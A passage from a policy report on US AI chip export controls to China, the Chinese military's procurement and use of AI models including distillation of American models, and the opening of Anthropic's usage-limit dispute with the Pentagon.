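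| Chip | Trillion 8-bit operations a second | Score | Link to other chips (gigabytes a second) | Over the 2022 limits | Over the 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 624 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

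Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for China by slowing the links on the A100 and H100. In 2023 the Bureau therefore dropped the link test and kept the score, which it renamed "total processing performance". It also added a test of performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip scoring only 1,600 now falls under the main control if its density is 5.92 or more, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*. This stops buyers from combining many small chips to match one restricted chip. Export Compliance Daily reported that officials expected the density test to cover the A800 and H800, but both score above 4,800, so dropping the link test was enough to restrict them.

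Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit under the new limits. A second, lower tier of control starts at a score of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. The H20 scores 2,368 and has a density of about 2.9.

The score is a poor measure of memory performance, where the H20 is strong. When a finished model writes an answer, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. The H20's memory delivers about 4 terabytes a second, compared with 3.35 for the H100. This makes the H20 a good chip for running existing models, though it is poor for training frontier ones. An armed force that wants to sift images or draft plans mostly needs to run models, so the threshold is a better guide to what a country can train than to what its military can use.

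### The H20 and H200 reversals

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to the company, officials based the requirement on the chip's memory and link speeds and cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In July the government promised to grant licences, and in August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia would give it 15 per cent of the revenue from these sales. By then Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20 and were discouraging companies from buying it, so few sales followed.

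Trump went much further that December, when he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 scores more than three times the 2023 threshold and nearly seven times as much as the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and have memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes a second. These limits include the H200 and the comparable MI325X from Nvidia's competitor AMD, but exclude Nvidia's newest products.

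The main conditions, as Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists them, are:

- Exports must not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers.
- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States.
- Buyers must screen their own customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.
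- The chips incur a 25 per cent tariff when they enter the United States on their way to China.

The export limit of half of American sales tightens over time, because American customers buy fewer H200s as newer chips replace them. The screening condition relies heavily on the buyer's compliance. The licence terms in the Federal Register require the recipient to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely, and the US government can't easily check this inside a Chinese data centre.

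By 11 May 2026 the Bureau had approved 879,868 chips for Chinese-linked companies, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell, according to the Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). But on 14 July the Bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported. Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026) noted that his assessment also covered Hong Kong.

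The US licensing process, which Nvidia says took more than half a year, explains some of the delay. But China was also limiting imports to encourage its companies to use domestic processors. It admitted the first H200s only in August, under its own import licences. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, each company had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland, so it could use those chips only in data centres abroad.

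Sales then rose. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion from licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* puts this at about 2.2 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Financial Express cited a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for permission to enter the mainland, and that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips would be $4,000 each, and an H200 costs tens of thousands of dollars. Nvidia may not have booked the revenue for most of those chips yet, or the number may be too high.

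On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. Nvidia did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Three days later the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the restrictions on chip sales were adequate. At the end of the month Chinese companies still had American approval to buy hundreds of thousands of H200s, but Nvidia was not shipping them any.

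### Who received the licences

The list of approved buyers matters because the original argument for the controls was military. Licensing data released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 19 November included 272,000 chips, 31 per cent of the total, for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, all of which the Pentagon has identified as having ties to China's military. The timing makes the decision look somewhat less careless. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that the Pentagon formally listed Alibaba, Baidu and BYD only in June, after the approvals. It had briefly added them in February and then withdrawn the list. But Tencent, with 150,000 chips, had been on the list since January 2025.

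These companies are large consumer businesses with many uses for compute, and being on the Pentagon's list doesn't establish that their chips serve the armed forces. But the Bureau argued in 2022 that nobody can reliably separate civilian from military use in China, and officials have not explained why screening customers would now work.

Press reports have also raised doubts about how carefully the Bureau checked buyers. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Kessler had pressed staff to approve sales faster. The New York Times visited the registered address of one approved buyer, New Matrix, and found an empty building. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* repeats this and adds that the company's owners have ties to a private equity firm under US trade restrictions.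 A Bureau spokesperson replied that the January rule imposes significant additional security requirements on applicants.

### Rationing chips to other countries

A ban on sales to China is only as effective as the controls on sales to its neighbours and trading partners. In its last week in office, the Biden administration tried to set worldwide controls through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The framework let eighteen close US partners buy chips almost freely, continued to bar sales to China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and gave every other country a quota. For most countries with a quota, the limit through 2027 was a combined performance score of 790 million, equal to about 50,000 H100s. Approved data-centre operators could exceed it. The framework also restricted the export of some closed models' parameters.

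Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the export control framework as a way to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to countries and companies that accepted certain safety and security measures. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework and would not enforce it in the meantime, according to the same firm's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. In the same announcement, the administration warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere could violate American export controls. The formal rescission took another 18 months. According to the law firm Pillsbury, companies had to judge the risk for themselves while the unenforced rule remained in the regulations.

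Trump replaced the quotas with negotiated deals, and that same month he announced agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia. In *Global Compute and National Security*, Egan (2025) of CNAS describes this as a shift towards using chips as a tool of diplomacy. The plan for the UAE includes a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The old quota would have allowed a tenth of that number over three years. The Saudi agreement involves more than $80 billion of investment between companies. Egan supports the partnerships on condition that security measures keep the chips from China and that neither country overtakes the United States in compute. Officials were still working out those measures when she wrote in July 2025.

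Chinese companies found that they could rent AI chips abroad when they could not buy them. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips as operators there built data centres to serve Chinese customers. One of those operators, Megaspeed of Singapore, is also suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China itself. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

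Days later the administration issued a rule on rented compute, which took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which uses the administration's preferred term for AI, states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), takes that statement as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule at all.

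A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese-owned company access to chips with a combined performance score of more than 12 million. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts that at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. It is equivalent to about 760 H200s. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the control also covers chips already installed, so an operator must get permission before it starts serving a large Chinese customer. Most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences.

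The Bureau maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited such rentals, since it covered exports "for" a Chinese company. It reminded exporters in guidance dated 31 May that this requirement still applied (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). But the Bureau had previously advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules, and, as WilmerHale notes, it had supported a bill in Congress to give it authority over such services. Companies that relied on the earlier advice have good reason to complain.

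The position is also inconsistent. A Chinese company needs special permission to rent computing power equal to 760 H200s in Malaysia, where the operator could cut off its access. Yet the Bureau has approved the sale of 150,000 H200-class chips to Tencent, which would keep them. One explanation is that the remote-access rule is aimed at Nvidia's newest chips, which China can't buy at all. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, thinks the controversy over Huang prompted the rule, and the rule's timing supports his view.

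### How far the controls have slowed China

Estimates suggest that China has far less AI compute than the United States. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's known AI computing clusters and China about 15 per cent. The data cover perhaps a fifth of the world's total at best, and Chinese owners have reasons to hide their largest sites. The estimate also counts clusters by location, so a data centre in Malaysia counts as Malaysian even if Chinese developers use all of it. It does not show how much compute the PLA, China's armed forces, can use.

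Smuggling narrows the gap by an unknown amount. In a 2025 CNAS study, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of 140,000. This range is too wide to show much more than that smuggling is substantial. High-end chips have continued to get through. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* mentions the recent discovery of B300 chips, which are far more powerful than the H200, in a data centre used by the state-owned China Telecom. A few hundred smuggled chips are too few to train a frontier model but could run one for a military user.

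China's own production was small when the H200 policy began. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. If this was right, the Bureau later licensed more than four times Huawei's annual output for sale to Chinese companies. Output has probably grown since, and James concludes that domestic chips already dominated the Chinese market by the time the H200 arrived. Yet Alibaba alone asked for about 950,000 American chips and got approval for 75,000. Buyers may ask for more than they need when they expect to get only part of their request, but requests on that scale suggest that Chinese developers were short of compute and preferred Nvidia's chips.

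Chinese AI models trail American ones by less than the gap in chips would suggest. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1 a little more than four months after OpenAI released o1, and R1 roughly matched o1's performance. Epoch AI calculated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. Open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the most advanced models by a similar amount of time.

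The lag is surprisingly short given the gap in compute. Egan reports that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of ability about every eight months. At that rate, a country with half the compute should reach the same level eight months later, and one with a fifth of the compute about 19 months later (8 × log₂ 5). The real lag is less than half of that. The calculation assumes that both sides put the same share of their chips into their biggest model and that neither learns from the other. In practice, the country that is behind can learn from the leader despite export controls on chips, because it knows what works, can read published research and may use distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one).

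The controls have probably held China back, but only by months. The exact number is uncertain because nobody can observe how Chinese developers would have done with unlimited Nvidia chips. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". His complaint is good evidence that the controls hurt, because sceptics cite DeepSeek more often than any other example to argue that they don't.

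Model lags are measured with tests of general skills such as mathematics and programming, not the performance of a radar or a drone, so they do not measure military power. Armed forces also need less compute than a consumer business. A small fraction of China's existing chips could probably handle the peak load on the Pentagon's system during the Iran campaign. Denying chips is therefore unlikely to keep the PLA from having a useful model, though it may keep it from having the best one in a given month.

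### Deny, sell or stop racing

Egan argues for denying China advanced chips because she thinks a government can control chips far more easily than algorithms or know-how. She also expects a lead in compute to grow, because the country with more chips can train better models, serve more users and run more of the experiments that lead to further advances. On this view, a lead of a few months could widen, and selling H200s would give up that lead. Many members of Congress agree. The House passed a bill on remote access in January 2026, and senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for advanced chips.

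Huang argued that keeping American companies out of China would give the market to Chinese chipmakers, who would use the income to catch up. Kessler defended the January rule in similar terms, saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Developers who build their software around Nvidia's chips find it expensive to switch, so sales today could keep China dependent on a supplier that the United States can cut off later.

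Selling chips to China to keep it dependent on American suppliers works only if China is willing to buy them. Beijing understood this strategy and restricted purchases of the H20 and then the H200 to avoid that dependence. The American policy reversals of 2025 gave it further reason to do so. The sales might still slow Huawei a little by taking some of its customers, but that benefit shrinks as Beijing turns away more chips, and any H200s that do reach China add to its compute immediately.

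Critics of both policies think the controls create a security dilemma that intensifies the race they are meant to help the United States win. In their account, the United States restricts chips to protect itself, China sees this as an attempt to hold it down and builds its own supply, and the United States responds to the new factories with tighter rules. Some of this has happened. Egan estimates that China has spent close to $100 billion on its chip industry through one state fund, and the Chinese foreign ministry responded to the rule on remote access by promising "necessary measures". Egan favours controls but warns that relying on them too heavily encourages other countries to look for non-American suppliers.

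However, China set up that fund in 2014, eight years before the first chip rule, and its leaders had wanted self-sufficiency in semiconductors for even longer, so the controls cannot have caused that ambition. They probably had a larger effect on Chinese companies, which had been content to buy from Nvidia and now had a commercial reason to give Huawei orders and engineering help. The case that the controls made the PLA adopt AI faster is weaker, because the PLA had its own reasons to do so.

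### Whether the lead has paid for safety work

An American lead in AI could make development safer. If American developers are seven months ahead, they could use some of that time for testing and alignment research and still finish first. This is one of the better safety arguments for export controls, but it holds only if the time is used that way.

The chip rules themselves contain no such decision. The Bureau justified the 2022 and 2023 rules by what China might do with the chips, and the rules place no duties on the American developers who benefit. The diffusion framework did make access depend on safety and security measures, but these applied mainly to foreign buyers and were meant mainly to prevent theft and diversion. The Trump administration dropped the framework two days before companies had to comply.

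The Pentagon has tried to extend its lead in AI. Hegseth claimed a lead in his January memorandum and still put speed first, though a lead of seven months would leave time to check each model for much longer than his 30-day target allows. Six days after he signed the memorandum, the Bureau published a rule that made H200 sales to China possible. Officials who thought the race too close to allow time for testing would have had little reason to sell China chips. The two decisions make sense together only if the administration believes that the H200 is too old to matter, or that the contest depends more on how fast armed forces adopt AI than on who has the compute.

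## The Chinese military's use of AI models

American officials justify the chip controls partly by citing what the People's Liberation Army (PLA) might do with AI. Most of what outsiders know about the PLA's use of AI comes from its tenders, patents and research papers. These are good evidence of what the PLA wants, but much weaker evidence of what its troops already have.

### Intelligentized warfare

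Chinese strategists divide the PLA's modernisation into three overlapping stages. Mechanization means acquiring tanks, ships and aircraft, informatization means connecting them through sensors and networks, and "intelligentization" (智能化) means using AI to speed up or automate decisions and operations. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon". In 2022 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress that China would develop unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities faster. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, an article on work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that the PLA has made much progress on the first two stages and is now pursuing the third.

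The PLA sees AI decision-support software in command posts as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps, according to CSET's *Summary of "China's Military AI Wish List"*. China has not fought a large war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, and CSET's researchers write that its leaders distrust their own chain of command. The PLA would have this motive even if the United States had no military AI. Many of its other requests are aimed at American forces, such as those for technology to find US ships and submarines or counter US satellites. Under Wallace's definition of an arms race, only the demand that comes from the rivalry would count.

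Military-civil fusion gives the PLA access to civilian technology. The State Council's 2017 AI plan called for AI to support command decisions, war games and defence equipment. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* describes a system in which the state steers universities and laboratories and lowers the barriers that keep private firms out of defence contracts. It cites a CSET study of 2,857 award notices for AI-related PLA contracts from 2023 and 2024. State-owned firms and defence institutes remained central to this market, but nearly three-quarters of 338 winning suppliers were newer vendors that reported no state ownership.

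Open-weight models make military-civil fusion even easier. Once DeepSeek or Alibaba publishes a model's parameters, a contractor can install the model for the PLA without the developer's help or knowledge. The PLA's use of a company's model is therefore poor evidence that the company works for the PLA.

### Tenders for DeepSeek, Qwen and other models

Researchers have studied the PLA's AI purchases in different ways. Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025) found 1,617 tenders containing the Chinese words for "smart" or "intelligence" among more than 850,000 procurement records since 2020, or about 0.2 per cent. A keyword count includes some products that involve no AI and misses AI bought under other names. CSET instead examined thousands of requests for proposals (buyers' descriptions of what they need) from 2023 and 2024. Most had small budgets and short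 deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests experiments and prototypes more than equipment for the whole force.

At first, some military researchers worked with American open-weight models. In 2024, Pomfret and Pang reported in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* that a team including researchers from the PLA's Academy of Military Science had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama to gather intelligence and answer military questions. The team trained its tool, ChatBIT, on only 100,000 military dialogues and did not say whether the PLA had put it into service. Meta replied that its terms forbid military use, but it has few ways to enforce them on a model that anyone can download.

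PLA contractors adopted DeepSeek's models within weeks of their release in December 2024 and January 2025. The models appeared in procurement records by the end of February, according to NZ Herald's *The name is Bot, James Bot*. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of procurement documents for DeepSeek-based tools over six months in 2025, on a platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day. In October 2025, NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms* reported that Reuters had seen a dozen such tenders and only one for Alibaba's Qwen.

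Later records include a wider range of models. The table lists requests reported in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, and in IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), which covers a report by two committees of the US House of Representatives.

| Date | Model or chip requested | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
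| July 2024 | Nvidia V100 or A100 | 10 million core hours of rented supercomputing |
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | Office network |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek | Cyber training range in Anhui |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B, with 16 Nvidia H100s | Modelling electromagnetic and infrared characteristics |
| July 2025 | Nvidia H20 | Simulating a "demonstration and verification system" |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, document writing, analysis of flight paths and images |
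| January 2026 | Qwen and DeepSeek | Command information system |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax | Writing software and building AI agents without internet access |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Medical records and clinical decisions |

IANS also mentions a 10 July notice for a cyber range, where staff can practise attacks and defence. The notice required DeepSeek to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", the same phrases as the Anhui notice of March 2025, so both may belong to one project. A count of tenders can include the same purchase more than once.

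The House committees reported with "moderate confidence" that a PLA cyber intelligence unit had a channel to Zhipu. Their evidence was that people associated with the unit had visited the company's Beijing headquarters several times. The committees did not say what the visitors discussed.

### Systems in use

Requests for proposals and contracts show what units wanted and what suppliers agreed to deliver, but not whether the systems worked or whether troops rely on them. McFaul and Bresnick warn that their records do not support comprehensive claims about adoption, and the House committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

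Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes*, a study of generative AI in Chinese military intelligence, notes that Chinese sources often write "large model" (大模型), a term that also covers AI that does not generate text or images. The researchers therefore counted a reference as generative AI only when other information confirmed it. They could often tell that the PLA had bought models and servers, but not what it wanted them for.

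Research papers need even more caution. According to The Decoder's summary of a *Reuters* report, Xi'an Technological University claimed that a DeepSeek-based system analysed 10,000 combat scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for a conventional planning team. That would be 3,600 times faster, but the figure does not measure the quality of the analysis.

The clearest uses so far are outside combat. A senior engineer at the Shenyang aircraft design institute, who worked on two Chinese fighter jets, said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek. The Georgetown researchers write that PLA officers and soldiers already use AI to simulate battlefields and model an enemy's behaviour. The Jamestown Foundation calls the adoption of DeepSeek "nascent" and finds that the police are also trying it out, mostly for basic tasks such as drafting documents. Pentagon staff first used GenAI.mil for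 similar work.

The PLA may be further ahead than public records show. China has tightened control over information about military and intelligence purchases, and the most sensitive ones are the least likely to appear on an open platform. But failed projects rarely produce a public notice either, so the records could also overstate the PLA's progress.

### Nvidia and Huawei chips

The PLA wants both American and Chinese chips. McFaul and Bresnick mention hundreds of requests for advanced American AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, but the examples they describe are small, such as sixteen H100s, which fill only two standard servers. Reuters also found 35 patent filings that mention the A100. The filings don't show when the applicants got the chips, which Chinese buyers could purchase freely until the export controls of October 2022.

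Jensen Huang has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk. Many of the tenders require domestic technology. Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company that has won one of the biggest DeepSeek contracts, builds its systems mainly on Huawei's Kunpeng processors and Ascend AI chips. But according to BusinessWorld, Reuters could not confirm a shift from Nvidia to Huawei or verify all the tenders the Jamestown Foundation had collected. PLA units probably accept Chinese chips where they are good enough and still want Nvidia's for some work.

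American chips also reach the PLA indirectly. DeepSeek and other companies trained their commercial models on Nvidia hardware, and the PLA then installed those models. McFaul and Bresnick conclude that slowing China's commercial developers would slow the PLA too. Their conclusion supports the 2022 decision to restrict sales to every Chinese buyer, military or civilian, but it does not show how much the PLA would lose, because the PLA could still download open-weight models from other countries, as ChatBIT's developers did.

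### Distillation and the Reuters investigation

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. If the teacher is a closed model, the developer sends it many prompts through the ordinary paid interface and stores the answers. The student then learns to predict those answers one token at a time. Each token adds a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability the student gave to the teacher's token. The penalty is 2.3 for a probability of 0.1 but only 0.1 for a probability of 0.9, so reducing the total penalty makes the student write more like the teacher. Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are especially useful, because the student can learn the steps as well as the result.

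AI companies routinely use distillation to make small, cheap versions of their own models. The dispute is about taking outputs from a rival's model without permission. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) illustrates the savings with a 2023 Stanford project that cost $600, compared with $82,000 to train Meta's Llama. The comparison exaggerates what distillation can do, because the Stanford team started from a Llama model that Meta had already trained and then trained it further on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model. Distillation still requires a capable base model, which takes far more compute to train.

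*Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026), a Reuters investigation published at the end of July 2026, drew on more than 80 academic papers and patents to examine how Chinese military researchers use the technique. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation had analysed over 60 of the papers, and Reuters checked the literature and added about two dozen cases. Cheung concluded that military scientists were systematically capturing the reasoning steps of Western models for surveillance, cyber warfare and tactical decisions.

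The full text, in NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI*, describes four cases:

- Researchers in PLA Unit 96941, a cyber and intelligence unit in Beijing, used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise military source code. They trained a domestic model on the summaries so that it could run entirely inside military networks.
- Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a model that monitors social media.
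- The National University of Defense Technology shrank an image-processing model to fit on drones, so that they could navigate and support targeting decisions with their communications cut.
- The Academy of Military Sciences ran a compact target-recognition model on tactical hardware in simulated operations at sea.

Only the first two descriptions name an American model. The drone and maritime projects could involve ordinary compression of a Chinese model, so the more than 80 documents do not necessarily all show the PLA copying American models.

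OpenAI, the White House, the Pentagon, the PLA and China's foreign ministry did not respond to Reuters. Anthropic said it does not offer Claude commercially in China and monitors for violations. It added that a distilled model may lose the original's safeguards, which would put dangerous abilities outside the developer's control. China has rejected American accusations about distillation as "hegemonism" and says US firms do the same. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, denied distilling Kimi K3.

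In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cyber security agency, CISA, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, and said the Chinese government probably knew. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* lists DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu). All except StepFun make models that appear in the PLA requests above. If the agencies are right, the PLA gets some benefit from American models whenever it installs one of these companies' models.

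The "DeepSeek-70B" in the May 2025 request is probably a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its own R1. If so, a PLA laboratory wanted to run an American model that had been trained to copy a Chinese one.

### Does the strongest model win?

Elbaum argues that military predominance comes from having the best models. American planning and targeting systems depend on commercial frontier models, so the Pentagon loses part of its advantage each time a Chinese developer copies one. On the Arena, a leaderboard based on users' preferences, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 17 per cent in 2023 to 2.7 per cent in 2026. Elbaum thinks distillation explains much of the narrowing, though he accepts that its exact share is hard to measure. He wants the armed forces to get important new models before the public does.

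The Cipher Brief calls a lead of a few months "effectively meaningless" in military terms, because armed forces take years to absorb AI. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the publication that once models are good enough, the advantage goes to the side with faster deployment, better operational data and closer integration with command systems. The Foreign Policy Research Institute likewise calls the rivalry an "adoption contest". Elbaum partly agrees, describing access to frontier models as necessary but not sufficient.

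The Chinese record fits the adoption view better. PLA units asked for open-weight models that they could run on their own machines, including some far smaller than DeepSeek's best. The American teacher models in the Reuters cases were also modest. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and Claude 3 Haiku was the smallest and cheapest model of its generation. A drone whose communications are jammed can use only the model on board, not a better one in a data centre. American forces face the same constraint, since OpenAI's contract gives the Pentagon access to its models only through the cloud.

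A stronger model might still be useful to the PLA, which made these choices when it could not openly buy the best American ones. A stronger model would probably help most in cyber operations. An attacker can use one without fitting it to a weapon or retraining thousands of soldiers, and it is useful as soon as it finds a software flaw that other models miss.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that an American developer tested Zhipu's newest open-weight model in September. The developer found it about as good at building complete cyber exploits as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committee concludes that Chinese models' assumed six-month lag no longer holds in cyber security. The committee's own example implies a lag of about five months, so the bigger change is that anyone can download Zhipu's model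 and remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of compute.

In their annual threat assessment of 18 March 2026, US intelligence agencies described China as the "most capable competitor in this field", as quoted by The Cipher Brief. They warned that China aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030 and that AI has already influenced targeting in recent conflicts. This judgement concerns China's AI as a whole and does not show whether the PLA is adopting AI faster than the Pentagon. The tenders do not show this either, because an experiment of three to six months is only the start of adoption.

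If adoption decides the contest, Scharre's point that proper testing strengthens a force matters more. Estes thinks the Pentagon's biggest obstacle is turning a prototype into a system that people trust enough to use in operations.

### Reliability and human control

Chinese military researchers have reported problems with AI models. According to the Jamestown Foundation, researchers at an army artillery academy found that DeepSeek's V3 sometimes produced unstable or high-risk tactical outputs, such as over-aggressive target assignments. Other defence institutes reported varying delays, results that were hard to reproduce on a strained network, and tests with too few samples. Some analysts fear that opaque AI decisions will erode human oversight of lethal force.

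The technical quality of this literature is uneven. The artillery academy's experts reportedly recommend V3 for small drones because it is more compact than R1, but the full versions of both have 671 billion parameters. Another paper puts DeepSeek's size at an eighth of GPT-4's, but OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size. Supporters of wide deployment propose federated verification, watermarks that make outputs traceable, and multifactor authentication. These measures mostly protect a model from tampering and leaks and would do little to prevent targeting errors.

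In a paper submitted to the United Nations in December 2021, China called on states to keep weapons under human control, make military AI more reliable and refrain from seeking absolute military advantage. In November 2024 Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But China would ban only autonomous weapons that meet several conditions at once, including that nobody can stop them after launch and that they kill indiscriminately, so a drone swarm that chose its own targets but had an off switch would fall outside the ban.

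China has no public counterpart to the GAO's audits or to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether PLA units test their systems as thoroughly as some PLA researchers advise, or whether competition with the United States has led the units to test less.

### The competition as seen from Beijing

The House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026) states that the US and Chinese governments both treat leadership in AI as a national security priority. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, testified to the same committee that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use and are not trying to reach AGI. If he is right, Beijing expects a long contest over applications, while many Americans expect a race with a definite end. Both sides could still hurry, because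 a government focused on applications also fears falling behind in them.

Chinese officials tend to present the United States as the side driving the competition. In October 2026 they objected when the US government told federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products from their systems, according to Associated Press' *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026). Public statements like these are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe. Tenders and academic praise are weak evidence too, because tenders come from individual units with local needs, and an academic at a military institute may praise DeepSeek because it is fashionable or because the state wants technological independence.

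American analysts have to advise on policy before they have better evidence. CSET recommends talks with China on minimum technical standards for decision-support systems. It also cites the PLA's short, cheap experiments as a reason for the United States to reform how it buys weapons and to experiment faster.

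## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on use

In late 2025 the Pentagon began disputing two conditions in Anthropic's usage policy. By the end of 2026 the government had declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. One federal court had struck down the first declaration, and another had upheld the second.

### The contracts of July 2025 and the two conditions

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon's chief AI office gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI got agreements with the same ceiling that summer.

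The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what Anthropic supplied. The armed forces used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers. Its usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", which roughly means letting the model choose and attack targets without a human decision.

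These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude Gov and had no technical way to block forbidden uses. The Pentagon did not treat the limits as a danger at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance with the limits in place, after 18 months of vetting.

### From negotiation to designation

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth's January memorandum later required similar wording in every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, from December to March. Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

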